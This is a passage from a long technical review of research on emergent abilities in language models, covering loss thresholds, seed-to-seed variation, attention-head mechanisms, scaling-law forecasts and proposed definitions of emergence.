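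Among the other 61 percent of tasks, only the breakthrough group resembles the emergent jumps that Wei and colleagues described in 2022. Steep S-shaped curves also counted as failures because they are hard to extrapolate, although Ruan and colleagues had forecast several such curves.

Lourie and colleagues also found that trends could change with seemingly harmless details. To compare models trained on different data, researchers measure the models' loss on a common set of text. On one question-answering task, changing that text from web pages to computer code reversed which training data looked better. Scores on a common-sense test followed a clean trend in one research team's models but rose and fell in those of another team, which had used a different number of answer options, among other differences. A forecast that succeeds under one setup may therefore fail on the same task under another.

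One apparent failure, on a yes-or-no reading test, arose because one set of models covered too narrow a range of losses to show a trend. The other set covered a wider range and did show a trend. Lourie and colleagues said their conclusion applied to current practice and that better techniques might overcome some of the problems.

Some of these problems begin with the small models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws for loss to models with only 4 to 34 million parameters, and found that the result depended mainly on how carefully they chose training settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not recover a reliable law. With 256, they got one that accurately forecast the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Better tuning therefore helps researchers predict loss from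 compute, but they still need a way to predict abilities from loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues said that abilities are often still impossible to predict in advance.

### Longer forecasts in 2026

In November 2026, another Stanford team that included Hashimoto reported a much longer forecast from models that score near zero. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made each test easier by giving models part of the solution, such as the first 30 percent of a worked answer or the whole answer with some words hidden. Small models that almost never solve a problem unaided then begin to succeed, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints grow.

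Leaving aside a floor and a ceiling, their formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The three β values are constants fitted to the data. A hint can therefore have the same effect as extra compute. If β₁ were 1 and β₂ were 4, revealing half of the solution would help as much as a hundredfold increase in compute. To forecast a larger model's score on the original test, the researchers entered its compute and set H to zero.

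They tried this on GSM8K with a family of models whose unaided scores stayed near zero up to 10²² operations of training compute. They used only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within 3 percentage points of its actual 25.9 percent. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across all the model families and tests they tried, including competition mathematics and a very hard general exam, the hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

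This thousandfold lead matches OpenAI's for GPT-4, but it was achieved without visible success in the small models. Without such success, finetuning had managed a lead of about fourfold at best. The new result depended on a good deal of help, since the hints in the GSM8K forecast came from a more capable model that had the worked solution in its prompt, and they influenced each token the small model chose. The simpler methods also need worked solutions, which may not exist for an ability that no person or model has yet shown. The main comparisons leave out cases in which even the largest model scored zero, so they can't show how often the method would forecast a rise that never comes.

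Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also used worked solutions. They ran an expert's solution through the model, without having it generate its own answer, and recorded at each token how highly the model had ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain it was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next step highly. Using such measures, they forecast accuracy later in a training run, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of existing methods.

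*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network called NeuNeu, instead of a formula, to forecast language models' scores. NeuNeu uses the first 20 percent of a training run to predict accuracy over the rest. On 66 tasks its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave the curve the true future loss. NeuNeu did better with the losses on individual tokens than with their average, which suggests that averaging discards useful information.

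These errors are small partly because many of the scores moved little. On MMLU, always guessing the average score from the training data would have been off by 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for NeuNeu. A forecast from the first fifth of a run also covers at most a fivefold increase in compute, and it comes after the developer has started paying for the run.

Forecasts based on compute can also go out of date. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of public models to estimate the score that the best models reach for a given amount of training compute. They fitted curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next. The curves stayed reliable on four of six benchmarks. In difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the earlier curve for the same compute. The team compared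 only models within the range of compute it had already seen, so these forecasts did not extend to larger scales.

### Loss as a limit on AI

Loss remains much easier to forecast than any of these scores, and in November 2026 leaders of OpenAI proposed using it to limit AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits with perplexity as the shared metric (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity rises and falls with the loss, so a lower figure means a model predicts text better. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

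Perplexity has a clear advantage for this purpose because a company can estimate a model's loss before training it, and so could tell whether a planned model would cross an agreed limit.

Models with equal perplexity may not have equal abilities if they learned from different data. Lourie and colleagues relied in their 2026 paper on a finding that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when their loss is the same, even if their sizes and designs differ. Competing companies, however, use different data. Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text, and the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.36 with the models' results on six hard benchmarks. A combination of the researchers' own measures reached 0.81. To compare their models by perplexity, companies would also have to agree on the text used to measure it, a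 choice that had reversed some of the comparisons in the 2025 paper.

Perplexity also covers only part of what makes a model capable. After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. A limit on perplexity could lead them to put more effort into that later stage.

Zhang and colleagues found that the gains from further training depend on the task. Models trained only to predict text scored close to the best further-trained models with the same initial compute on a test of broad knowledge, but far below them on difficult mathematics and on following instructions. A limit on perplexity after the first stage of training would miss those later gains.

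To choose a limit, the companies would also need to know which abilities appear at which perplexity. So far, researchers have mostly made successful forecasts for mathematics, coding and exam questions, where they already have the answers, and not for the dangerous abilities that a limit would be meant to prevent.

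## 2024 to 2026: jumps that remain under smooth metrics

A limit on perplexity would make most sense if particular abilities appeared at particular levels of loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for such levels in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens from the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on twelve benchmarks.

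### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss instead of size, and the results of all three models fell on a single curve for each benchmark. A small model late in training scored about the same as a large model early in training if their losses were equal.

On eight benchmarks, scores rose steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. These four were MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the school math problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

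All four use all-or-nothing metrics, so Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with smooth ones. The probability of the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving every option equal probability, because the models were becoming less overconfident without learning anything about the answers. The score improved beyond 0.75 only after the loss had passed the threshold.

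Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the mirage paper's LaMDA plots. They suspected that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each Brier score by the number of options, because one plotted score would otherwise be too low for the smallest model. Under that rule, a model that gave every option equal probability would score 0.25 on a question with two options and 0.19 on one with four, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. If they are right, most of the smooth improvement in those plots came from falling overconfidence. But they inferred the scoring rule from the plots, so their reading is plausible but not established.

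The multiple-choice format probably doesn't explain the flat stretch, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues thought the four benchmarks that improved late were harder.

These results are stronger evidence that abilities emerge unpredictably than that they emerge sharply. Scores rose gradually past the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps, but extrapolating from its flat part would still miss the rise. The evidence from smooth metrics also covers only the two exams, because Du and colleagues did not rescore the math problems, where a strict metric could hide early progress.

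### Defining emergence by loss

Du and colleagues kept the form of the definition by Wei and colleagues but replaced size with loss: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In their notation, performance above chance is

f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold, and f rises as L falls.

This definition can explain why the same ability appeared at such different sizes in different model families. The table gives a rough illustration, based on the scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues, of how many parameters a model would need to reach a loss of 2.2 with different amounts of training data.

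| Training tokens | Parameters needed for a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 9 billion |
| 300 billion | 2.5 billion |
| 3 trillion | 0.8 billion |

A researcher who looked only at size would find three thresholds here, and one who looked at loss would find one. (The calculation is only an illustration, because Hoffmann and colleagues measured loss on different text from Du and colleagues.)

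That difference in text is also the definition's main weakness, as Du and colleagues acknowledged. Loss depends on the tokenizer and the training data, so a loss of 2.2 has no special meaning for another company's models. They suggested measuring all models on a common set of text, but even then, equal loss may not mean equal ability. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* cites work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had matching perplexity but very different abilities after a shift in the data.

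Du and colleagues could not check their threshold on other teams' models. They found that loss also tracked performance on easier benchmarks in two public families, Meta's LLaMA and a research family called Pythia. But the largest Pythia model was still at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints.

The new definition also does not solve the forecasting problem. Developers can use scaling laws to predict when a planned model will reach a loss of 2.2, but nobody knows that an ability emerges at that loss until some model has passed it.

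### Why a model might learn nothing and then almost everything

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a threshold and explained its cause. They invented 320,000 people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and wrote these facts in varied sentences. They mixed the biographies into ordinary web text and trained models with 14 to 410 million parameters on the mixture. They credited a model with knowing a fact only if it completed the sentence exactly.

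Small models remembered almost none of the facts in the biographies. Above a certain size, accuracy rose quickly to more than 60 percent. That size was smaller when biographies made up more of the training text. The share of biographies also had a threshold. Models with 70 million parameters scored near zero when biographies made up 10 to 25 percent of the text, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent.

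Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. Gu and colleagues extended one run of a 70-million-parameter model until it had trained on each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero.

Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity and training allocates it wherever it reduces the total loss most. Suppose that successive units of capacity used for web text reduce the loss by 9, 7, 6, 4 and 3 points, because the easiest patterns come first. Storing all the biographies takes three units, each of which reduces the loss by 5 points. A model with three units uses them all for web text and learns no biographies. A model with six units uses the additional three for biographies and learns all of them.

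This is not visible in the total loss. Each added unit reduces it by 9, 7, 6, 5, 5, 5 and then 4 points, so the returns diminish smoothly. The example also shows why a smaller share of biographies raises the threshold. If each biography unit reduced the loss by only 3.5 points, the model would use a fourth unit for web text first.

Gu and colleagues tested the theory by removing data. Their 410-million-parameter models had learned almost nothing from a set of 1.28 million biographies. With fewer people in the set, each person would appear more often, and storing each biography would be worth more. Accuracy rose to about 40 percent when they kept 56.25 percent of the biographies, but was near zero when they kept 62.5 percent.

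They reported that the transitions also appear in validation loss, the loss on text held out from training. This contradicts the mirage claim more directly than a jump in accuracy does, because the mirage paper's derivation assumes that loss falls smoothly. Here the loss on all text can fall smoothly while the loss on the biographies does not.

The thresholds are also predictable. According to the theory, the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.283 for the data used. The measured exponent was 1.152. Doubling a model's size therefore let it learn facts that were 45 percent as common, compared with a predicted 41 percent. So a sharp change can be both real and predictable, although the small models' scores on the biographies would not have shown that it was coming.

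The biographies are much more uniform than real text, which probably makes the transitions sharper. Gu and colleagues wrote that a source such as Wikipedia mixes facts and ideas of very different difficulty, each with its own threshold, so the overall change may be less visible. They found similar transitions when models had to calculate the slope between two points, but left more complex reasoning for later work.

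### Two hundred runs that differ only in the seed

A scaling plot usually shows one training run at each model size. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues asked in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* how much a model's abilities depend on the seed.

They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. To make this feasible, the models wrote the answer backwards and had hints marking each digit's position. The team varied either depth, from 1 to 12 layers, or width, from 1 to 12 attention heads, and trained 200 models at each size. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250 at each size.

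At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters. Some runs had learned to handle longer numbers and did well, while others of the same size, trained on the same kind of data, failed almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their average score both rose gradually. The most common score jumped at the size where successful runs began to outnumber failed ones.

The table uses invented numbers to show how a single run per size can turn these gradual changes into very different curves. A failed run scores 2 percent at every size.

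| Model size | Chance of success | Score if successful | Average over many runs | One run each, lab A | One run each, lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| 2 | 35% | 45 | 17 | 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 50% | 60 | 31 | 2 | 60 |
| 4 | 65% | 75 | 49 | 75 | 75 |
| 5 | 80% | 90 | 72 | 90 | 90 |

Labs A and B trained the same models on the same data and scored them with the same metric. Lab A's first three runs failed and its last two succeeded, so it would report an emergent ability at size 4. All of lab B's runs succeeded, so it would report steady improvement.

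With these numbers, a lab has a 42 percent chance of seeing one clean change from failure to success and a 2 percent chance of getting lab B's slope. More than half the time, the scores would go up and down as successes and failures alternated. Researchers have seen curves like this, and Rosie Zhao and colleagues suggested that clustering may explain them.

The real curves varied in the same way. On the counting task, seed 93 produced the most abrupt curve and seed 205 the straightest. These were the extremes among 250 seeds, so they show what is possible rather than typical. Using the same seed at every size also doesn't make the runs comparable, because a small model's random weights have no meaningful relation to those the same seed produces for a larger model.

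Rosie Zhao and colleagues then checked whether strict scoring had created the clusters. They took the loss on the token that the model predicted worst in each sum, averaged it over all the sums, and found that the clusters remained. This measure has no built-in threshold, but it emphasizes a model's worst mistake. The team chose it because errors are rare and an average over all tokens would obscure them. A defender of the mirage claim could reply that the ordinary average loss might look smoother.

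The addition task had one real threshold. A cluster of successful runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers or two attention heads, which Rosie Zhao and colleagues interpreted as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above this threshold, so a researcher with one run per size would probably place it too high.

Clustering can also produce the U-shaped curves that Wei had offered as evidence against the mirage claim. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the models became wider. The successful runs improved throughout, while the chance of success fell and then rose again.

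### Clusters in a pretrained language model

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Rosie Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of public language models, and randomized the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 seeds.

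When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the data, the models with half a billion parameters split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25 percent, which is chance level. With 5 percent MMLU data, most runs scored near zero, and with more than 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all reached that level with only 10 percent MMLU data. The clusters also appeared in the loss on MMLU answers, and in a statistical test, a result this uneven had less than a 0.1 percent probability if there were only one cluster. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth cluster.

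These results are weaker evidence about knowledge than the benchmark's name suggests. A score near zero is far worse than guessing and means the model did not give a valid answer such as A or B. Many of the "successful" runs had learned to name an option but chose little better than at random. The experiment therefore mostly shows that learning the answer format can depend on luck. All 80 runs also started from the same pretrained model, so they might vary less, or in different ways, than 80 models trained from scratch.

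In an experiment on English grammar, researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a wrong one, which moves the first auxiliary verb. The models were then tested on sentences where the two rules give different results. For example, "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" In one version of the experiment, three-layer models mostly scored around 70 percent because they applied neither rule consistently. Individual six-layer models were more consistent, but they differed more from one another, with most scoring 100 percent and some scoring zero.

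Neither side's original position fits these results well, because the metric did not create the clusters, and an ability may become possible at a different size from the one where the curve jumps. Rosie Zhao and colleagues concluded that forecasters need to predict both the chance that a run will succeed and how well a successful run will do. A few runs per size may not reveal both clusters. If each run has a 50 percent chance of success, three runs will all have the same outcome a quarter of the time.

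### What changes inside the model

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for when a successful run acquires an ability. They used Pythia models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten seeds at each size. Each run has 154 public checkpoints, most 1,000 training steps apart.

Baherwani and colleagues gave the models very simple tasks. In one, the prompt contained a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and the model had to supply the missing number. Other tasks included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence had received something. They counted an ability as present once the model assigned the highest probability to the correct token.

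All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to complete the repeated string, while some of the smaller ones never did. The training step at which a model learned it varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

This probability is a smooth metric, but early progress can still be hard to see in it. If the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.05, the loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 3.0, yet the change would hardly show on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. The leap is therefore good evidence that strict scoring isn't the only cause of a jump, but weaker evidence that nothing was improving beforehand.

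Baherwani and colleagues traced the leap to the model's attention heads. For every token, each head computes weights that determine how much information it takes from each earlier token. Before the leap, the relevant heads spread their weights almost evenly. Afterwards, one took information mainly from the previous token and another from the matching place in the earlier copy of the string. Together, these two patterns are enough to find the next number.

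They tested this explanation by moving attention patterns between checkpoints:

1. They ran the prompt through the first checkpoint that answered correctly and recorded each head's attention weights.
2. They ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, which answered incorrectly, and substituted one head's recorded weights at a time.
3. They selected the 16 heads that raised the probability of the correct answer most, leaving out heads that had only learned to put more weight on the first token.
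4. They substituted the recorded weights for the selected heads together.

The earlier checkpoint then recovered most of the later one's performance. It had lacked only the attention patterns that pick out the relevant parts of the prompt. The experiment doesn't explain why those patterns formed when they did, and the team chose the heads because they had the largest effect on this prompt.

Baherwani and colleagues found a partial answer using an artificial task. They trained one-layer transformers to read 16 bits and output 16 more, each determined by whether the number of ones in three particular positions was odd or even. This resembles the parity task that Barak had described. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped. The drop they examined in detail came when two attention heads learned to attend to the positions that determined one output bit. In a harder version with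 eight positions per bit, models made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but they learned the task in under 1,000 steps when the researchers pushed the attention weights toward the right positions.

Models with more attention heads consistently did better on this task. Baherwani and colleagues suggested that each head searches for useful patterns independently, so a model with more heads is more likely to find one. If each head had a 5 percent chance of finding one, for example, a model with 8 heads would succeed 34 percent of the time and one with 32 heads 81 percent. This would explain why the chance of success rises smoothly with size even though each success is sudden.

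### Jumps during training and jumps across sizes

The leaps in the Pythia models happened while a single model was training, whereas the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected in 2022 appeared mostly in comparisons of finished models of different sizes. So evidence of one kind of jump isn't automatically evidence of the other.

Sudden learning can produce a jump across sizes because training stops at a fixed point. The Pythia runs end at step 143,000. If a small model would typically learn to complete a repeated string around step 200,000 and a larger one around step 50,000, then at the end of training the small model will usually fail and the large one will usually succeed. If both had learned it by step 50,000, a plot of the finished models would show no jump, however suddenly each had learned. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, small models failed mainly because they lacked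 capacity, and more training did not help.

Much of Du and colleagues' evidence also comes from within training runs. Most of the points on their main curves are checkpoints of the same three models. The plots show the loss at which an ability began to improve, but comparing the three finished models could not reveal a jump across sizes, because all three had passed the threshold by the end of training.

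Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss had equal abilities, but in experiments with many seeds, Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that models with very similar training loss could differ completely on a particular task. The type of test may explain part of the difference. MMLU has 14,042 questions and draws on many skills, so lucky and unlucky outcomes could average out. On a test of a single skill, the result depends on whether the model developed that skill.

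Baherwani and colleagues saw something similar even within one task. The models learned to complete different repeated strings at different points in training, so the researchers tracked one prompt at a time. The score on a benchmark made up of many such prompts would rise more gradually than the scores on individual prompts. It would jump only if many prompts improved together, which might happen if they rely on the same attention heads. In the 410-million-parameter models, the important heads for different strings overlapped nearly five times as much as expected by chance.

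All of these models are small compared with the ones that started the dispute. Gu and colleagues used models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and Du and colleagues up to 32 billion, but the experiments with many seeds used toy models or language models with at most 1.5 billion, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. The small models show that sudden, random learning can happen and can still appear when the metric changes, but not that it caused any of the jumps on Wei's list.

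Every Pythia model with at least 160 million parameters learned to complete the repeated string, so the outcome no longer depended on chance at those sizes. Chance might still affect whether larger models learn harder abilities, or those models might have enough capacity and data to learn most things reliably. Baherwani and colleagues left this open and described the abilities they had studied as relatively elementary.

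### No sharp transition among thousands of models

Sun and Wang (2025) studied a very large number of public models instead of running a few controlled experiments. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports their argument that most evidence for sharp jumps comes from a handful of famous models. *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs*, a 2024 preprint that used the same statistical methods, likewise objected that most assessments cover a limited number of models and data points.

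Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One set covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The other covered 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks, including mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve relating model size to score, allowing for differences between model designs.

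None of the twelve curves had a sharp transition. Scores changed continuously with model size, though some curves were U-shaped or wavy. Gains levelled off at around 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and around 84 billion on the harder ones. Beyond those sizes, gains became unpredictable, and scores declined on three of the harder benchmarks. Sun and Wang called this pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

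Sun and Wang's smooth curves are important evidence against any general claim that abilities switch on at a particular size. If most models began to solve school math problems at about 10 billion parameters, a sample this large should show a steep rise there. Sun and Wang got these curves from ordinary benchmark scores, without changing the metric. They also took whole benchmarks from a public ranking, which left them less room to choose tasks that suited their argument.

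But an average over many models can hide jumps in each of them. Suppose five model families each go from 0 to 80 percent in a single step, at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters respectively. The average across the families then rises steadily over those five sizes, from 16 to 32, 48, 64 and 80 percent.

Real model families do differ this much. Du and colleagues noted that a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the LLaMA model had more and better training data. Sun and Wang's allowance for model design may not solve the problem. If it only moves a family's curve up or down, it can't correct for families that improve at different sizes.

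Their method also favors smoothness. They fitted a generalized additive mixed model, which draws flexible but continuous curves and would represent a true break as a steep slope, so only the absence of steep slopes, not of breaks, is informative. The leaderboard also includes many models that developers had trained further after the initial stage, and Snell and colleagues had found that finetuning on a task makes the rise begin in weaker models. Mixing these models with ones that had no further training would spread the rise over a wider range of sizes.

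Famous single cases have the opposite problem, because people remember them for their jumps. The BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues labeled as emergent shaped the debate far more than the tasks that improved smoothly. Eight of the twelve benchmarks in Du and colleagues' experiment had no threshold, so someone who read only about the other four would get a very different impression of how language models improve.

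Random variation between runs adds to this exaggeration. In the example with five model sizes, the average score never rose by more than 23 points from one size to the next, yet 42 percent of labs would see a clean change from failure to success. If those labs published their curves and the others dismissed theirs as noisy, readers would conclude that the ability always appeared suddenly. Retraining the same models with new seeds would expose the mistake, but few teams can afford this for a large model.

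Measuring how often jumps occur would take many training runs of a single model family at closely spaced sizes, scored with both strict and smooth metrics. Rosie Zhao and colleagues came closest to this, but because repeated training is expensive, they used only toy models and partly retrained ones.

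## 2025 and 2026: new definitions of emergence and a standard summary

Sun and Wang had found smooth curves across thousands of models, while the experiments with many seeds showed abrupt differences between individual runs. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers argued that such curves, whether smooth or sharp, could not show whether an ability was emergent, and they wanted to redefine emergence.

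### A simpler description instead of a sharp curve

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, went back to what emergence means in physics. On their account, a system has emergent properties if a few large-scale quantities are enough to describe it and predict its behavior, without most of the small-scale detail. A molecular simulation of a liquid has to track the position and momentum of every molecule, whereas fluid dynamics needs only bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. The new description can become available gradually ("There is no requirement for discontinuity"), and they take this to be what Anderson meant by "more is different".

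In a language model, the small-scale details are the weights and the numbers the network computes from them. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, may allow a simpler description. It formed an internal representation of the board without being given one. The finding did not involve comparing models of different sizes. Krakauer and colleagues still consider the evidence incomplete. Another study concluded that the representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to predict moves.

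A sharp jump in performance isn't enough to show emergence either. A computer program may fail every test until its author adds the last loop, and then pass them all. Krakauer and colleagues would not call that jump emergent, because completing a program does not give it a new, simpler description. Barak's tasks, in which every step has to be right, seem to produce much the same kind of jump. Even if Barak is right that those jumps are real, they would not count as emergence under this definition.

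Krakauer and colleagues also question Wei and colleagues' comparison with phase transitions. Water freezes as a single variable, temperature, changes, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of a plot stands for billions of interdependent parameters, a huge body of text, or both.

They list five conditions, and write that "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organization that has a simpler description.
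2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, and its new organization has a new description.
3. Compression: the system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
4. Novel bases: the system finds a set of building blocks, an internal "alphabet", with which it encodes regularities.
5. Generalization: abilities that the system gained on one task help it with different ones.

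Only the second condition refers to abrupt change, which must come with a new description. Krakauer and colleagues are less clear about how many conditions an ability has to meet, writing "at least some" in one place and "one or more" in another. A model could also meet the fifth condition on test results alone, although they insist elsewhere that researchers must look inside the network.

They insist on this because they distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, large numbers of simple parts following simple rules produce complex behavior. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure, although nothing designed or selected its atoms to do so. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has absorbed facts and rules from complicated surroundings, as brains, economies and language models do.

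A language model that starts to answer chemistry questions may have organized its training text into a compact theory, or it may have stored enough of the text to answer them. Its test scores could be the same either way. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behavior alone cannot establish emergence in knowledge-in systems such as language models, and that researchers need to identify the internal mechanism.

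This standard is hard to meet for the models in the original dispute, because outsiders could not inspect the weights of PaLM, Gopher or GPT-3. It is also less useful for forecasting, because someone worried that the next model will be able to find security flaws needs to know when that will happen, whether or not the ability has a compact explanation.

### A survey adopts the new test

Krakauer and colleagues complained that almost everyone writing about emergence in language models had lost sight of this idea, and cited Berti and colleagues' survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, as an example. In their August 2026 revision, Berti and colleagues adopted the standard Krakauer and colleagues had set out. They now write that an abrupt curve is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for emergence in Anderson's sense.

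Berti and colleagues turn the standard into a three-part test. Researchers should check whether a small circuit inside the network tracks the ability, whether changing the circuit changes the behavior, and whether the circuit "screens off" the weights, meaning that someone who knows the circuit's state learns nothing more about the behavior from the rest of the network.

The attention patterns that Baherwani and colleagues moved between checkpoints come close to passing this test. They restored most but not all of the performance, so they don't fully screen off everything else. Few abilities have been studied even this much, and Berti and colleagues acknowledge that most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have not been tested against the new standard.

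The survey does not apply the change throughout. It still reviews the literature under the 2022 definition. Its main section begins by describing abilities that "appear abruptly" at a certain scale and do not result from gradual improvement, so a reader who stopped there would think Wei and colleagues had simply been right.

### Emergence as synergy

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, proposed calling a system's behavior emergent only if its parts jointly carry information about an outcome that no part carries alone. They call this synergistic information and measure it in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

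Their worked example is an AND gate, a circuit with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The output is 1 a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits of information, and the two inputs together provide all of it. One input alone provides 0.31 bits. If that input is 0, the output must be 0, but if it is 1, the output could be either.

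Riedl and Rosas measure synergy as the most information a message could give about the output without revealing anything about either input separately. The best such message is whether the inputs match. The output is 0 if they differ, and equally likely to be 0 or 1 if they match. On average, this message gives 0.31 bits of information about the output, which is the gate's synergy.

The result depends on the method. Riedl and Rosas also describe a common rule that compares how much information each input provides alone and counts the smaller amount as redundant, or shared by both. Under that rule, the two inputs share 0.31 bits, neither provides anything unique, and the remaining 0.5 bits are synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no single method is best for every purpose.

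Riedl and Rosas contrast their definition with the one by Wei and colleagues, which they say can pick up artifacts of the metric. They write that their own "does not hinge on how performance is scored". This seems too strong, because researchers still have to choose the outcome. Suppose a model writes a two-digit answer and a separate part of the network produces each digit. If the outcome is whether the whole answer is right, the model behaves like an AND gate and has synergy, but if the outcome is whether the first digit is right, only one part matters and the synergy is zero. Switching between these outcomes is much like switching between exact string match and a score for each token. Riedl and Rosas do say that their theory does not determine the choice of parts, outcome, timescale or method, and they recommend checking several.

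The standard is also easy to meet. In practice, Riedl and Rosas treat any positive amount of synergy as enough, and even an AND gate has some. Almost any network that combines its inputs would pass, so the definition can't distinguish the abilities of large models from those of small ones. It is better suited to comparing parts of a network. Riedl and Rosas describe a study of several model families in which attention heads in the middle layers worked together synergistically, while those in the early and late layers mostly carried redundant information. Networks with random weights had no such core, so the models must have acquired it in training. The researchers analyzed the heads in pairs because the full calculation becomes intractable with six or more parts.

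### Three questions in place of one

The new definitions help separate three questions that were conflated in the original dispute: whether the score jumps, whether anyone can forecast the jump, and whether something inside the model changes abruptly.

Many scores do jump under all-or-nothing metrics, as Wei and colleagues claimed. The mirage claim holds for GPT-3's arithmetic, but it fails as a general explanation because it does not account for Du and colleagues' thresholds or the clusters in the seed experiments.

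Zhao points out that a late rise can also come from mixing questions of different difficulty. The table uses invented scores for a test in which half the questions are easy and half are hard.

| Model size | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 60 | 40 | 50 |

The overall score stays flat until the third size because the models get worse on the easy questions while improving steadily on the hard ones. All-or-nothing scoring does not contribute to this pattern. A researcher who changed the metric might miss the cause, but would find it by scoring the easy and hard questions separately.

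Wei and colleagues' claim about forecasting still holds if taken literally, since extending the flat part of a score curve does not predict the rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecasts with hints contradict the broader reading, that no measurement of small models can predict a jump. These forecasts support Schaeffer's optimism that people could see new abilities coming, but not the method the 2023 paper suggested, because the successful ones relied on more than a change of metric.

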